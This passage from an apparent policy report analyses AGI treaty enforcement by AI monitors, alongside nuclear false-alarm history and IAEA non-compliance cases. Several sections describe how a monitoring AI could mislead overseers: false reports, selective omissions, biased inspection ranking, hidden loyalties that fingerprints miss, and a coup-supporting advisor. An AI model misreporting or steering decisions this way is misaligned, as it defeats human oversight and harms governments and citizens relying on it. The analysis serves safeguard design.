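A regime could also become permanent gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes "accumulated delegation", in which people hand over one task after another. This permanently disempowers them only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Under an AGI treaty, governments might close their inspectorates because the enforcer does the work better. Twenty years later, nobody would know how to search a data centre, and switching off the enforcer would leave the ban unenforced. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that values built into such systems in 2026 could still govern people whose values had changed.

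The MIRI draft has no autonomous enforcer, but it shows how hard it is to define when a halt should end. Its halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The draft suggests several possible conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work, but leaves the details open. Somebody would have to judge whether each condition had been met, and the officials best placed to judge might lose their jobs if they said yes. Goertzel's fixed term of 200 years avoids that conflict of interest but is inflexible. If people learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and Goertzel recommends that they be patient.

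*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a world government would have no outside competitors to bring it down, so its constitution could last an extremely long time. That makes early mistakes in a global enforcement treaty especially harmful.

### How far a monitor that only reports avoids the danger

Even a monitor that can only send reports, and so can't cut the power to its engineers' building, holds a map of the world's chips, images of military sites and perhaps the names of AI researchers. A government that copied this data could use it to spy on companies, choose bombing targets or track its critics.

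The monitor could also give false reports, because its goals were wrong or someone had tampered with it. If it invented a covert project, inspectors would find something else at the site, such as a cryptocurrency mine. The visit would be wasted and the monitor would lose credibility. Inspections protect against invented projects only if governments inspect before they strike. Omissions are harder to catch, because nobody inspects a building that the monitor never reported. Treaty members could secretly set up mock sites to test whether it reported them. This would expose a monitor that often failed to report sites, but one that ignored only a particular government's sites would pass unless the mock sites appeared to belong to that government.

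The AI could influence decisions without making a false statement. It might rank small companies first for inspection until the year's inspections had run out, or describe the same power load as consistent with AI training in one country and with cryptocurrency mining in another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns that AI information systems do more than report events. Davidson and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which military officers all rely on one AI for advice and whoever controls it has every copy advise them at the same moment to support a coup.

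A detection-only design is still considerably safer, because any abuse requires humans to believe the monitor and act on its reports. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese agencies would each gather their own evidence, so they could contradict the monitor. This safety advantage would shrink if the agencies replaced their analysts with the same monitor, and disappear if a treaty body grew tired of approving alerts and let the monitor approve them.

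### Whether a halt makes authoritarian rule less likely

The MIRI drafters think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism than their plan, even though governments could abuse the plan's central control of AI infrastructure and tracking of researchers. They expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power, and little could stop them from making it permanent. The drafters think a halt would give governments time to prepare. They add that much of what the plan needs already exists, since the United States inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people.

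Their account of the present course has support from Davidson and colleagues, who don't propose a halt. They call the risk of a few people using AI to take over a country alarmingly high, and consider it serious even if several companies have similar AI. But this assessment depends on very advanced AI arriving fairly soon and staying in few hands.

The comparison also depends on how long the halt lasts, because a small annual risk can become a large one over decades. To use invented figures, suppose the present course has a 20% chance of ending in permanent authoritarian rule, and a halt has a 1% chance of doing so each year. After about 22 years, the halt is the riskier choice, even if it completely removes the original danger. If the annual risk is 0.2% instead, the halt stays safer for about 110 years.

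That annual risk would grow with the amount of surveillance. If algorithms kept improving at the rate the drafters cite, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years, and monitoring would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers. The drafters think this would be morally undesirable, which is one reason they want to ban some research. But enforcing that ban would mean monitoring probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

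MIRI defends a treaty that humans enforce. Its argument would be much weaker for a treaty that relied on a near-superintelligent AI to enforce it. A few people might then control the only AI of its kind, which is the outcome the halt is supposed to prevent.

### What the safeguards cost

The drafters suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Davidson and colleagues propose more specific safeguards for military AI and AI companies, and many of these would also suit an enforcing AI.

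The safeguard that slows enforcement least is to give the enforcer narrow tools. If it can only suspend chip licences, it can act immediately but can't hack a hospital or send robots after its engineers. This weakens deterrence, because the enforcer can't reach unlicensed chips and violators may hope to get their licences back.

Governments could also divide the keys to an enforcing AI's more dangerous powers among several people. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several senior officials to approve orders to military AI, possibly with a judicial veto. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of abusing a key and a 90% chance of approving a justified response.

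| Approval needed | Chance of abuse | Chance of a justified response |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 90% |
| Two out of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two of three keyholders protects against both abuse and refusal better than a single key does, though the second approval takes time. The advantage shrinks if two keyholders are close allies, since they may abuse their keys together or refuse together. Requiring approval for every case would also end autonomous enforcement, so a treaty might let the AI suspend licences by itself and require approval only for cyberattacks.

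An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but only if someone other than the enforcer can impose it. Member states could do this by licensing the enforcer's own chips for a year at a time. This would weaken deterrence towards the end of each year, since a state that expected the renewal to fail could time its project to finish after the licence expired. Any member whose consent was needed for renewal could also demand favours in return.

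Several independent systems could check one another. If two systems each catch 95% of real projects and both have to agree, they will act on only about 90%, and the faster one has to wait for the slower. If either can act alone, neither has to wait, but an attacker needs to capture only one. Davidson and colleagues warn that separate suppliers offer little protection if all of them depend on AI from the same project. A cap on training would make that dependence more likely, because few developers could legally build a second system.

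The enforcer should also have no control over its own updates. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing AI development between teams, having several people review the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others can detect tampering. These safeguards slow down updates, so a violator who finds a disguise that works can keep using it until humans approve a fix. A government that benefits from the gap in enforcement could delay its approval.

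A fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the model since the fingerprint was taken, so it can't reveal a loyalty the model already had. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Rival governments would therefore want to see the enforcer's training data, but that data could also teach them how to evade the enforcer.

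Governments might abandon any of these safeguards under pressure. Davidson and colleagues expect less scrutiny during wars and other emergencies, though they think measures that no leader can remove alone are more likely to survive. For an enforcer, the pressure would be greatest when a covert project seemed nearly finished and one government argued there was no time to wait for the second key.

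## The record of automated nuclear warning and retaliation

Nuclear commanders have worked under similar pressure since the early 1960s. Their computers may report an attack that would destroy many of the weapons needed to retaliate, and commanders have only minutes to decide whether the report is true. Several false alarms show how people have handled such reports, and a Soviet system called Perimeter shows how far one government went towards automating retaliation.

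### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. It is meant to get land-based missiles off the ground before the enemy destroys them in their silos. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the option has been part of US strategy since the late 1970s.

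A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites would detect the heat of its engine shortly after launch, and ground radars would pick it up several minutes later. Officers then had to compare the signals, confer by telephone and reach the president. The president would have three to seven minutes of the half hour, according to a memoir by former defence secretary Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A 1975 estimate was that US missiles would take about seven minutes to reach high altitude after the president had decided. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive sooner and destroy the command posts first.

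Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that launch on warning would make an attack on US missile fields risky and unattractive. Around 1960, analysts for the National Security Council had already pointed out that commanders can recall bombers but not missiles, and questioned whether the United States would ever launch missiles on a warning alone. In 1979 William Odom, a military aide in the White House, wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that launch on warning adds little deterrence, because even if Russia destroyed all 450 US land-based missiles, US submarines would still carry 1,050 warheads.

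President Reagan's policy was to keep Soviet planners uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning, without relying on that option irrevocably. This was a deliberately weaker commitment than an automatic response, and it resembles the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja defend for sabotage of AI projects.

### How often the alarm sounded

When US sensors picked up something unusual, duty officers at four command posts discussed it by telephone. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. A machine that fired at every possible threat would have fired about twice a week. Four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, and none led to a missile attack conference, which included the president.

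Two of the four serious alarms involved real objects. In October 1979, a radar on the West Coast tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told his superior the same day that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to call in the defence secretary and the national security adviser, but he considered it and held off. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the 4 a.m. call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

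The other case was a Soviet training exercise in March 1980. One missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The remaining two alarms came from the warning system's computers.

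### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a simulated attack and had somehow entered the live system, which automatically passed it to other command posts. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board.

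In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a memo in which Brown explained the incident to Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. They had direct lines to the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

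Other accounts conflict with Brown's. Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their planes. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown wrote his classified memo the same month, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

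Nobody established exactly what went wrong. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer was to blame. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money.

In a message to Carter published by the State Department, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained that, from what he had heard, nobody had told the president about the alarm. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts weren't rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

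### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The test messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that 2,020 land-based missiles appeared on the screen four minutes later. NORAD's own screen showed nothing because it got its data by another route, and NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to everyone else.

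Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had reason to doubt the attack because no satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but it took 32 minutes to close the conference.

Meanwhile, one fixed procedure went ahead when it was no longer needed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Standing rules required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off when such a conference was called. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and according to a command history published by the National Security Archive, it stayed up for about three and a half hours.

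NORAD then installed software to catch the error, but on 6 June the software missed it when it recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Afterwards, SAC's duty officers were instructed, under most conditions, to check NORAD's data against the sensors before alerting crews. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war. Gates's memoir gives a more alarming account. He recalls that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*,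 moved it to 3 June 1980 after new documents were released. The June date fits the numbers better, since SAC's screen first showed 200 missiles and later 2,020 more. If Gates's account is right, a false alarm that the duty officers had recognised within minutes still nearly reached the president as a real attack.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet system signalled that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge that night, decided the alarm was false and refused to pass it to Moscow. Kimball quotes his explanation that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". According to UPI (2019), sunlight glaring off high clouds caused the alarm.

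Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had also distrusted the new system and that ground radars showed no missiles. He decided in about five minutes, without being certain. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from his own later interviews, so this account is less reliable than the American record.

The alarm came in a year when, according to a secret US review from 1990, the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so passing on the alarm would not necessarily have led to war. But he told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues would have reported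 an attack, in which case whether the alarm was passed on depended on who was on duty.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, a large research rocket took off from the coast of Norway. On Russian radars it looked like the start of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they saw that it was no threat to Russia.

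Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. It is unclear how close Yeltsin came to a decision, since his own statement is the main evidence that he activated the system at all.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that a US strike on Moscow would kill everyone able to order retaliation. Perimeter, which they developed in the 1980s, was meant to ensure that their missiles would still launch. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), based on interviews and Soviet papers, is the best-known account of how it worked:

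1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If there had been explosions and the leadership was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers went ahead, they launched command rockets, which flew over the country and transmitted launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

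The Archive therefore calls Perimeter semi-automatic. In the terms used for the two treaty designs, it was a pre-authorised rule with humans in the loop at the final step. It is uncertain how much freedom the officers had to refuse. Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who studied the system, was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

Hoffman reports that Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, in which computers alone would give the order, but rejected it because they were unwilling to remove the last human check. The precedent is useful because even a government afraid of losing its entire leadership kept people in the decision. His account relies largely on what participants remembered years later, so it is weaker evidence than a declassified record of the decision would be.

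Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, told *Wired* in 2009 that the system was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real before launching. Automation could therefore give humans more time to decide. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter the United States.

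### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a US president too little time to respond. They suggested that the country might need an AI system that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces by itself, using responses decided in advance.

Their proposal was riskier than Perimeter in one important way. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A system built to beat a fast missile would have to act on a warning, before any explosion, so it would be vulnerable to the kinds of errors that caused the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

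Luke O'Brien, a US Army officer, replied that machine learning is unreliable in situations unlike its training data, and that an enemy could deceive it. There are also no real nuclear attacks for it to learn from. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre and otherwise a strong supporter of AI, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use it. Wright's argument about submarines also applies. If enough weapons would survive an attack, the president doesn't need a machine to respond within minutes.

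### What caught the errors

None of these alarms led to a launch. Many people credit human judgement for this, but there are reasons to draw a more limited conclusion.

| Alarm | What the system showed | Why officers doubted it | Would a machine that required two kinds of sensor to agree have held back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A mass attack | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Yes |
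| June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 more | Sensors detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense | Yes |
| September 1983 | Five missiles | Too few for an attack, and radars detected nothing | Yes |
| January 1995 | One rocket | Its path was no threat to Russia | Probably not, because the rocket was real |

In the first three cases, the most important safeguard was a second kind of sensor that didn't share the first one's fault. A machine can compare the readings from two sensors, but people were more useful when the facts were strange in a way no designer had anticipated, such as a reported attack with only five missiles.

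The Norwegian rocket incident is the closest parallel to the undeclared building with the cooling towers. The radars correctly detected a rocket, just as a satellite and a power meter might correctly detect thousands of computers running day and night. More radars would only have confirmed that the rocket was there. The crews needed to know its purpose, which somebody in Moscow already knew.

People also helped cause the alarms by choosing to test software on a live warning computer and by designing a line check that looked like an attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable computers. In 1985, the GAO found that the false events had not stopped.

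The record also can't show how often people would judge alarms correctly. If officers had only an 80% chance of stopping each dangerous false alarm, they would still stop four in a row about 41% of the time. The cases also all come from a world that survived, since a failure might have left nobody to record it. And because no attack ever came, an officer who ignored every alarm would have had a perfect record. The cases are evidence that people can recognise a false alarm, but not that they would recognise a real attack and respond in time. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the crews could have coped if a real attack had followed a burst of stray data.

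Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that the false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. A 1980 briefing published by the Archive put Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year, so the chance of one in any given half hour was only about 0.3%. A crisis would be more dangerous because it can last for weeks and make people more likely to believe an alarm.

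Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. Everyone they asked agreed, but they found almost no formal study of the question. The same reasoning would favour keeping an AI monitor separate from whoever enforces the treaty.

### How far the comparison carries over to AGI enforcement

The biggest difference between nuclear warning and treaty enforcement is time. Petrov couldn't send anyone to look at the missile silos, but a treaty body that had months could send inspectors to a suspect building. So the usual argument for automating nuclear retaliation, that humans are too slow, is much weaker as an argument for automating treaty enforcement.

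Enforcement also doesn't have to kill anyone. The nearest nuclear equivalent to suspending a chip licence is SAC's order to start the bombers' engines. SAC gave the order before anyone had confirmed an attack and could cancel it within minutes. Brown accepted such steps as a precaution, but they still carried some risk. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. A rival could react similarly if it took a suspension for the start of a wider attack on its data centres.

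A treaty monitor would have to watch thousands of sites with many different owners, whereas NORAD was mainly looking for one kind of attack from one enemy. Officials would therefore have less attention to give each alarm, although an enforcer could limit its response to a single building. Missile launches are also much easier to recognise, because satellites can detect the heat from a rocket engine and the missile's path soon shows where it is going. A data centre's owner can hide the building or disguise its purpose, so missed detections are likely to be a bigger problem for a treaty than they were for NORAD.

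The case for automatic enforcement is stronger for AGI than for nuclear weapons in one respect. If a president dismissed a real warning of a nuclear attack, the country would suffer terribly, but its submarines could still retaliate, and that prospect helps deter an attack. Governments that dismissed a real warning about an uncontrollable AGI might have no means left to respond.

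## How states have acted on inspectors' findings

Arms control already uses detection-only designs, in which inspectors report violations and governments decide what to do about them. These governments have had far more time than the officers who judged missile warnings, and they have often taken years to act. They may delay because nobody has found the violation, because they doubt the evidence, or because they accept it but still don't want to act. An AI monitor could help find violations sooner and perhaps convince governments sooner, but it can't make them willing to act.

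### From the inspectors to the Security Council

States without nuclear weapons that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. An accusation is supposed to go through four steps:

1. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the IAEA's director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states.
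2. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. A simple majority is enough, and nobody has a veto.
3. The Board tells the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council.
4. The Council can demand that the state stop, impose sanctions or authorise force. This takes nine of its 15 votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it.

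New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* points out that the IAEA's statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance. The third step is therefore mandatory, but the Board has treated it as optional. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) examined the agency's cases, including Iraq, Libya and Syria, and found that none had followed the prescribed process.

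The Board also lacks an agreed definition of non-compliance. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Iran exploited differences between how the agency treated Iran's violations and how it treated those of Libya, South Korea and Egypt. Numerical limits that apply to every state would make it harder for a violator of an AGI treaty to do the same.

### North Korea

IAEA inspectors began work in North Korea in May 1992. The government said it had separated plutonium only once, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, and its Board saw US satellite photographs of attempts to hide one of them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April 1993, less than a year after the inspections began, the Board found it in non-compliance.

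The Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. China opposed sanctions, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated a freeze on plutonium production. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT, then tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme, thirteen and a half years after the Board's finding.

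The bottleneck was will. Detection had been quick at Yongbyon, though inspectors never found the enrichment work.

### Iran

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then documented about eighteen years of undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA's Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, largely because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment during negotiations. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006. The main obstacle to stopping the work was detecting it until 2002, and states' unwillingness to act after that. Iran kept adding centrifuges under sanctions for years, until a deal in 2015 cut their number by about two-thirds.

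On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again. Its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which had belonged to a programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board concluded that inspectors couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but it didn't conclude that Iran was building a bomb. It also put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for talks between the United States and Iran.

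Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States joined in nine days later. The vote probably didn't cause the attack, since Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations the previous November. The two allies also didn't fully agree on the threat, as US intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

The attack damaged the plants but also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war began in February 2026.

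Before the 2025 attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency couldn't tell where it was or what had happened to it, according to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026). According to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Iran argues that inspections during the war would help its enemies choose targets. If an AI monitor's reports led to missile strikes, the owners of a data centre could refuse to cooperate with it for the same reason.

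The official process was much slower than the bombing. In June 2026, a year after its finding, the Board said only that it was ready to address the report to the Council, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It voted to send the report on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. But those two countries had no veto on the Board, which took 15 months to send the report because other governments also preferred to wait.

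### Syria's chemical weapons

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could at first establish that someone in Syria had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN to name the culprits. A year later, the investigation blamed Syrian government forces for two chlorine attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that autumn Russia repeatedly vetoed extending the investigation, which ended in November.

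In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name culprits itself. Its new team first did so in April 2020, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. That mild penalty came four years and eight months after the joint investigation first blamed Syria. Some governments disputed the evidence, but the main obstacle was a lack of will to act, because Russia was protecting its ally.

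Other governments used force much sooner. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after a sarin attack in April 2017. In April 2018, it bombed Syrian sites with Britain and France a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. The OPCW didn't blame Syria for the Douma attack until January 2023. The three governments had correctly identified who was responsible for Douma, but the 2017 strike hadn't prevented that attack.

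### Russia and the missile treaty

A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The right to inspect sites lapsed in 2001, and each side then had to rely on its own intelligence. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The United States kept most of its evidence secret and did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. Its NATO allies formally endorsed the accusation in December 2018. Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019, five years after the accusation.

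The allies held back mainly because they weren't convinced. The United States had been convinced from the start, but it had no good remedy, because leaving the treaty would also free Russia from its limit. The treaty's dispute commission couldn't settle the matter because both sides had to agree. A council of only the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, would have the same weakness.

### The delays compared with an AGI project

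| Case | Finding or accusation | Formal response | Delay | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | UN sanctions, October 2006 | 13 years 6 months | Will |
| Iran, first finding | September 2005 | UN sanctions, December 2006 | 1 year 3 months | Will |
| Iran, second finding | June 2025 | Report to the Security Council, September 2026 | 1 year 3 months | Will |
| Syria | August 2016 | Loss of OPCW voting rights, April 2021 | 4 years 8 months | Will |
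| Missile treaty | July 2014 | End of the treaty, August 2019 | 5 years | Belief, then the lack of a remedy |

Whether such delays would let a violator of an AGI treaty succeed depends on which estimate of breakout time is right. In Gan's examples, a violator needs 4.4 to 12 months, so every response in the table would come too late. In the AI Futures Project's plan, a secret project would need more than a decade, which would leave time for every response except the sanctions on North Korea. *Additional research for Plan A*, also from the AI Futures Project, reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

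Gan's model also shows how fast a response has to be for a pause to hold. In the model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own AI development. With Gan's illustrative values, the pause is worth joining only if countries have at least 6.89 months to discover and answer a violation. Gan assumes that restarting takes no time, but any delay shortens this window by the same amount. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up, restarting can therefore take at most 5.1 months. A year into the pause, the follower needs only 8.61 months, and the limit falls to 1.7 months.

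Political paralysis can also undermine the pause by making a response uncertain. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating if the other country always responds. If it responded to only half of its findings, the chance of being caught would have to double to 64%, and the extra monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth. With the same figures, the pause would remain worthwhile only if the countries responded to at least about 65% of findings.

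A single government can restart its own programme without a vote, so the response in Gan's model could be much faster than UN sanctions. But restarting revives the race that the treaty was meant to stop.

The five delays aren't typical of arms control either, because they come from its hardest cases. A News reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,400 locations and reached conclusions about 179 states. Most of those states never needed punishing. The delays also partly reflect how much time governments thought they had. Leaders who believed an AI in a data centre could kill everyone within months might act sooner, though governments that feared nuclear war still didn't act quickly against North Korea.

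### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

The 2015 Iran deal included "snapback", a way around the veto. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any state still in the deal could formally complain that Iran was breaking it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one of them could bring the sanctions back alone, and Russia and China couldn't block their return.

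Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Russia and China failed to win a delay, and the sanctions returned 30 days after the complaint. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since July 2019, but the Europeans waited six years because they wanted to save the deal. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected because it had already left the deal. The right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025, which gave the Europeans a reason to stop waiting.

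The veto then hampered the sanctions again. Russia and China don't recognise the sanctions' return, and in September 2026 they blocked a US draft to extend UN monitoring of them (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Snapback can automatically restore the legal duty to apply sanctions, but governments still have to apply them.

An AGI treaty could avoid the six-year wait by letting a refused inspection start the countdown. Nobody would then have to decide when to accuse an ally or a trading partner. A 30-day countdown would fit within the 1.7 months available after a year, according to Gan's figures, with about three weeks to spare. If the penalty were sanctions, they could still fail for lack of enforcement, as they have with Iran.

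### Majority votes and responses agreed beforehand

The OPCW vote of 2018 shows that a majority can restore an investigation after a veto has ended it. A majority can also put a case on the agenda, as the Security Council did in October 2026 when it voted 11 to 2 to discuss Iran. Russia and China voted against the meeting but couldn't block it, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. Neither vote could force a powerful state to change its behaviour. In an AGI treaty, majority rule would be most useful for findings and inspections, because the votes of many states can make them more credible.

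Governments could also agree on a response before they know whom it will affect. Goldschmidt (2008), a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed that the Security Council pass a general resolution covering future cases of non-compliance. A model protocol would temporarily give inspectors more authority in a country that had broken the rules. He drew on North Korea and Iran, where the agency's ordinary powers had been too weak. The first automatic consequence of a violation would therefore be closer inspection, which does little harm if the accusation is wrong.

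Findlay favours creative and skilful statecraft over a rigid formula because every case has raised different problems. A fixed response in 2003, for instance, might have ended the European talks that got Iran to suspend enrichment. How far this objection to fixed responses applies to an AGI treaty depends on how varied the violations would be. Racks of undeclared chips are a fairly standard violation. A fixed first step, such as switching them off under inspection, might suit most cases, though a voluntary confession would need different treatment.

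### When waiting helped

In 1994 US commanders expected a war with North Korea to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within three months. The United States negotiated instead, which avoided that risk and kept the Yongbyon reactor shut down for eight years. An automatic strike after the Board's finding would have risked war a year earlier, before anyone had tried to negotiate.

Delay also helped in Syria at first. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, President Obama prepared air strikes but put them off to ask Congress for approval. Within weeks, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to disarm Syria, which then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. Air strikes would probably have destroyed much less. By contrast, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 before inspectors had finished searching for weapons, and Iraq turned out not to have them.

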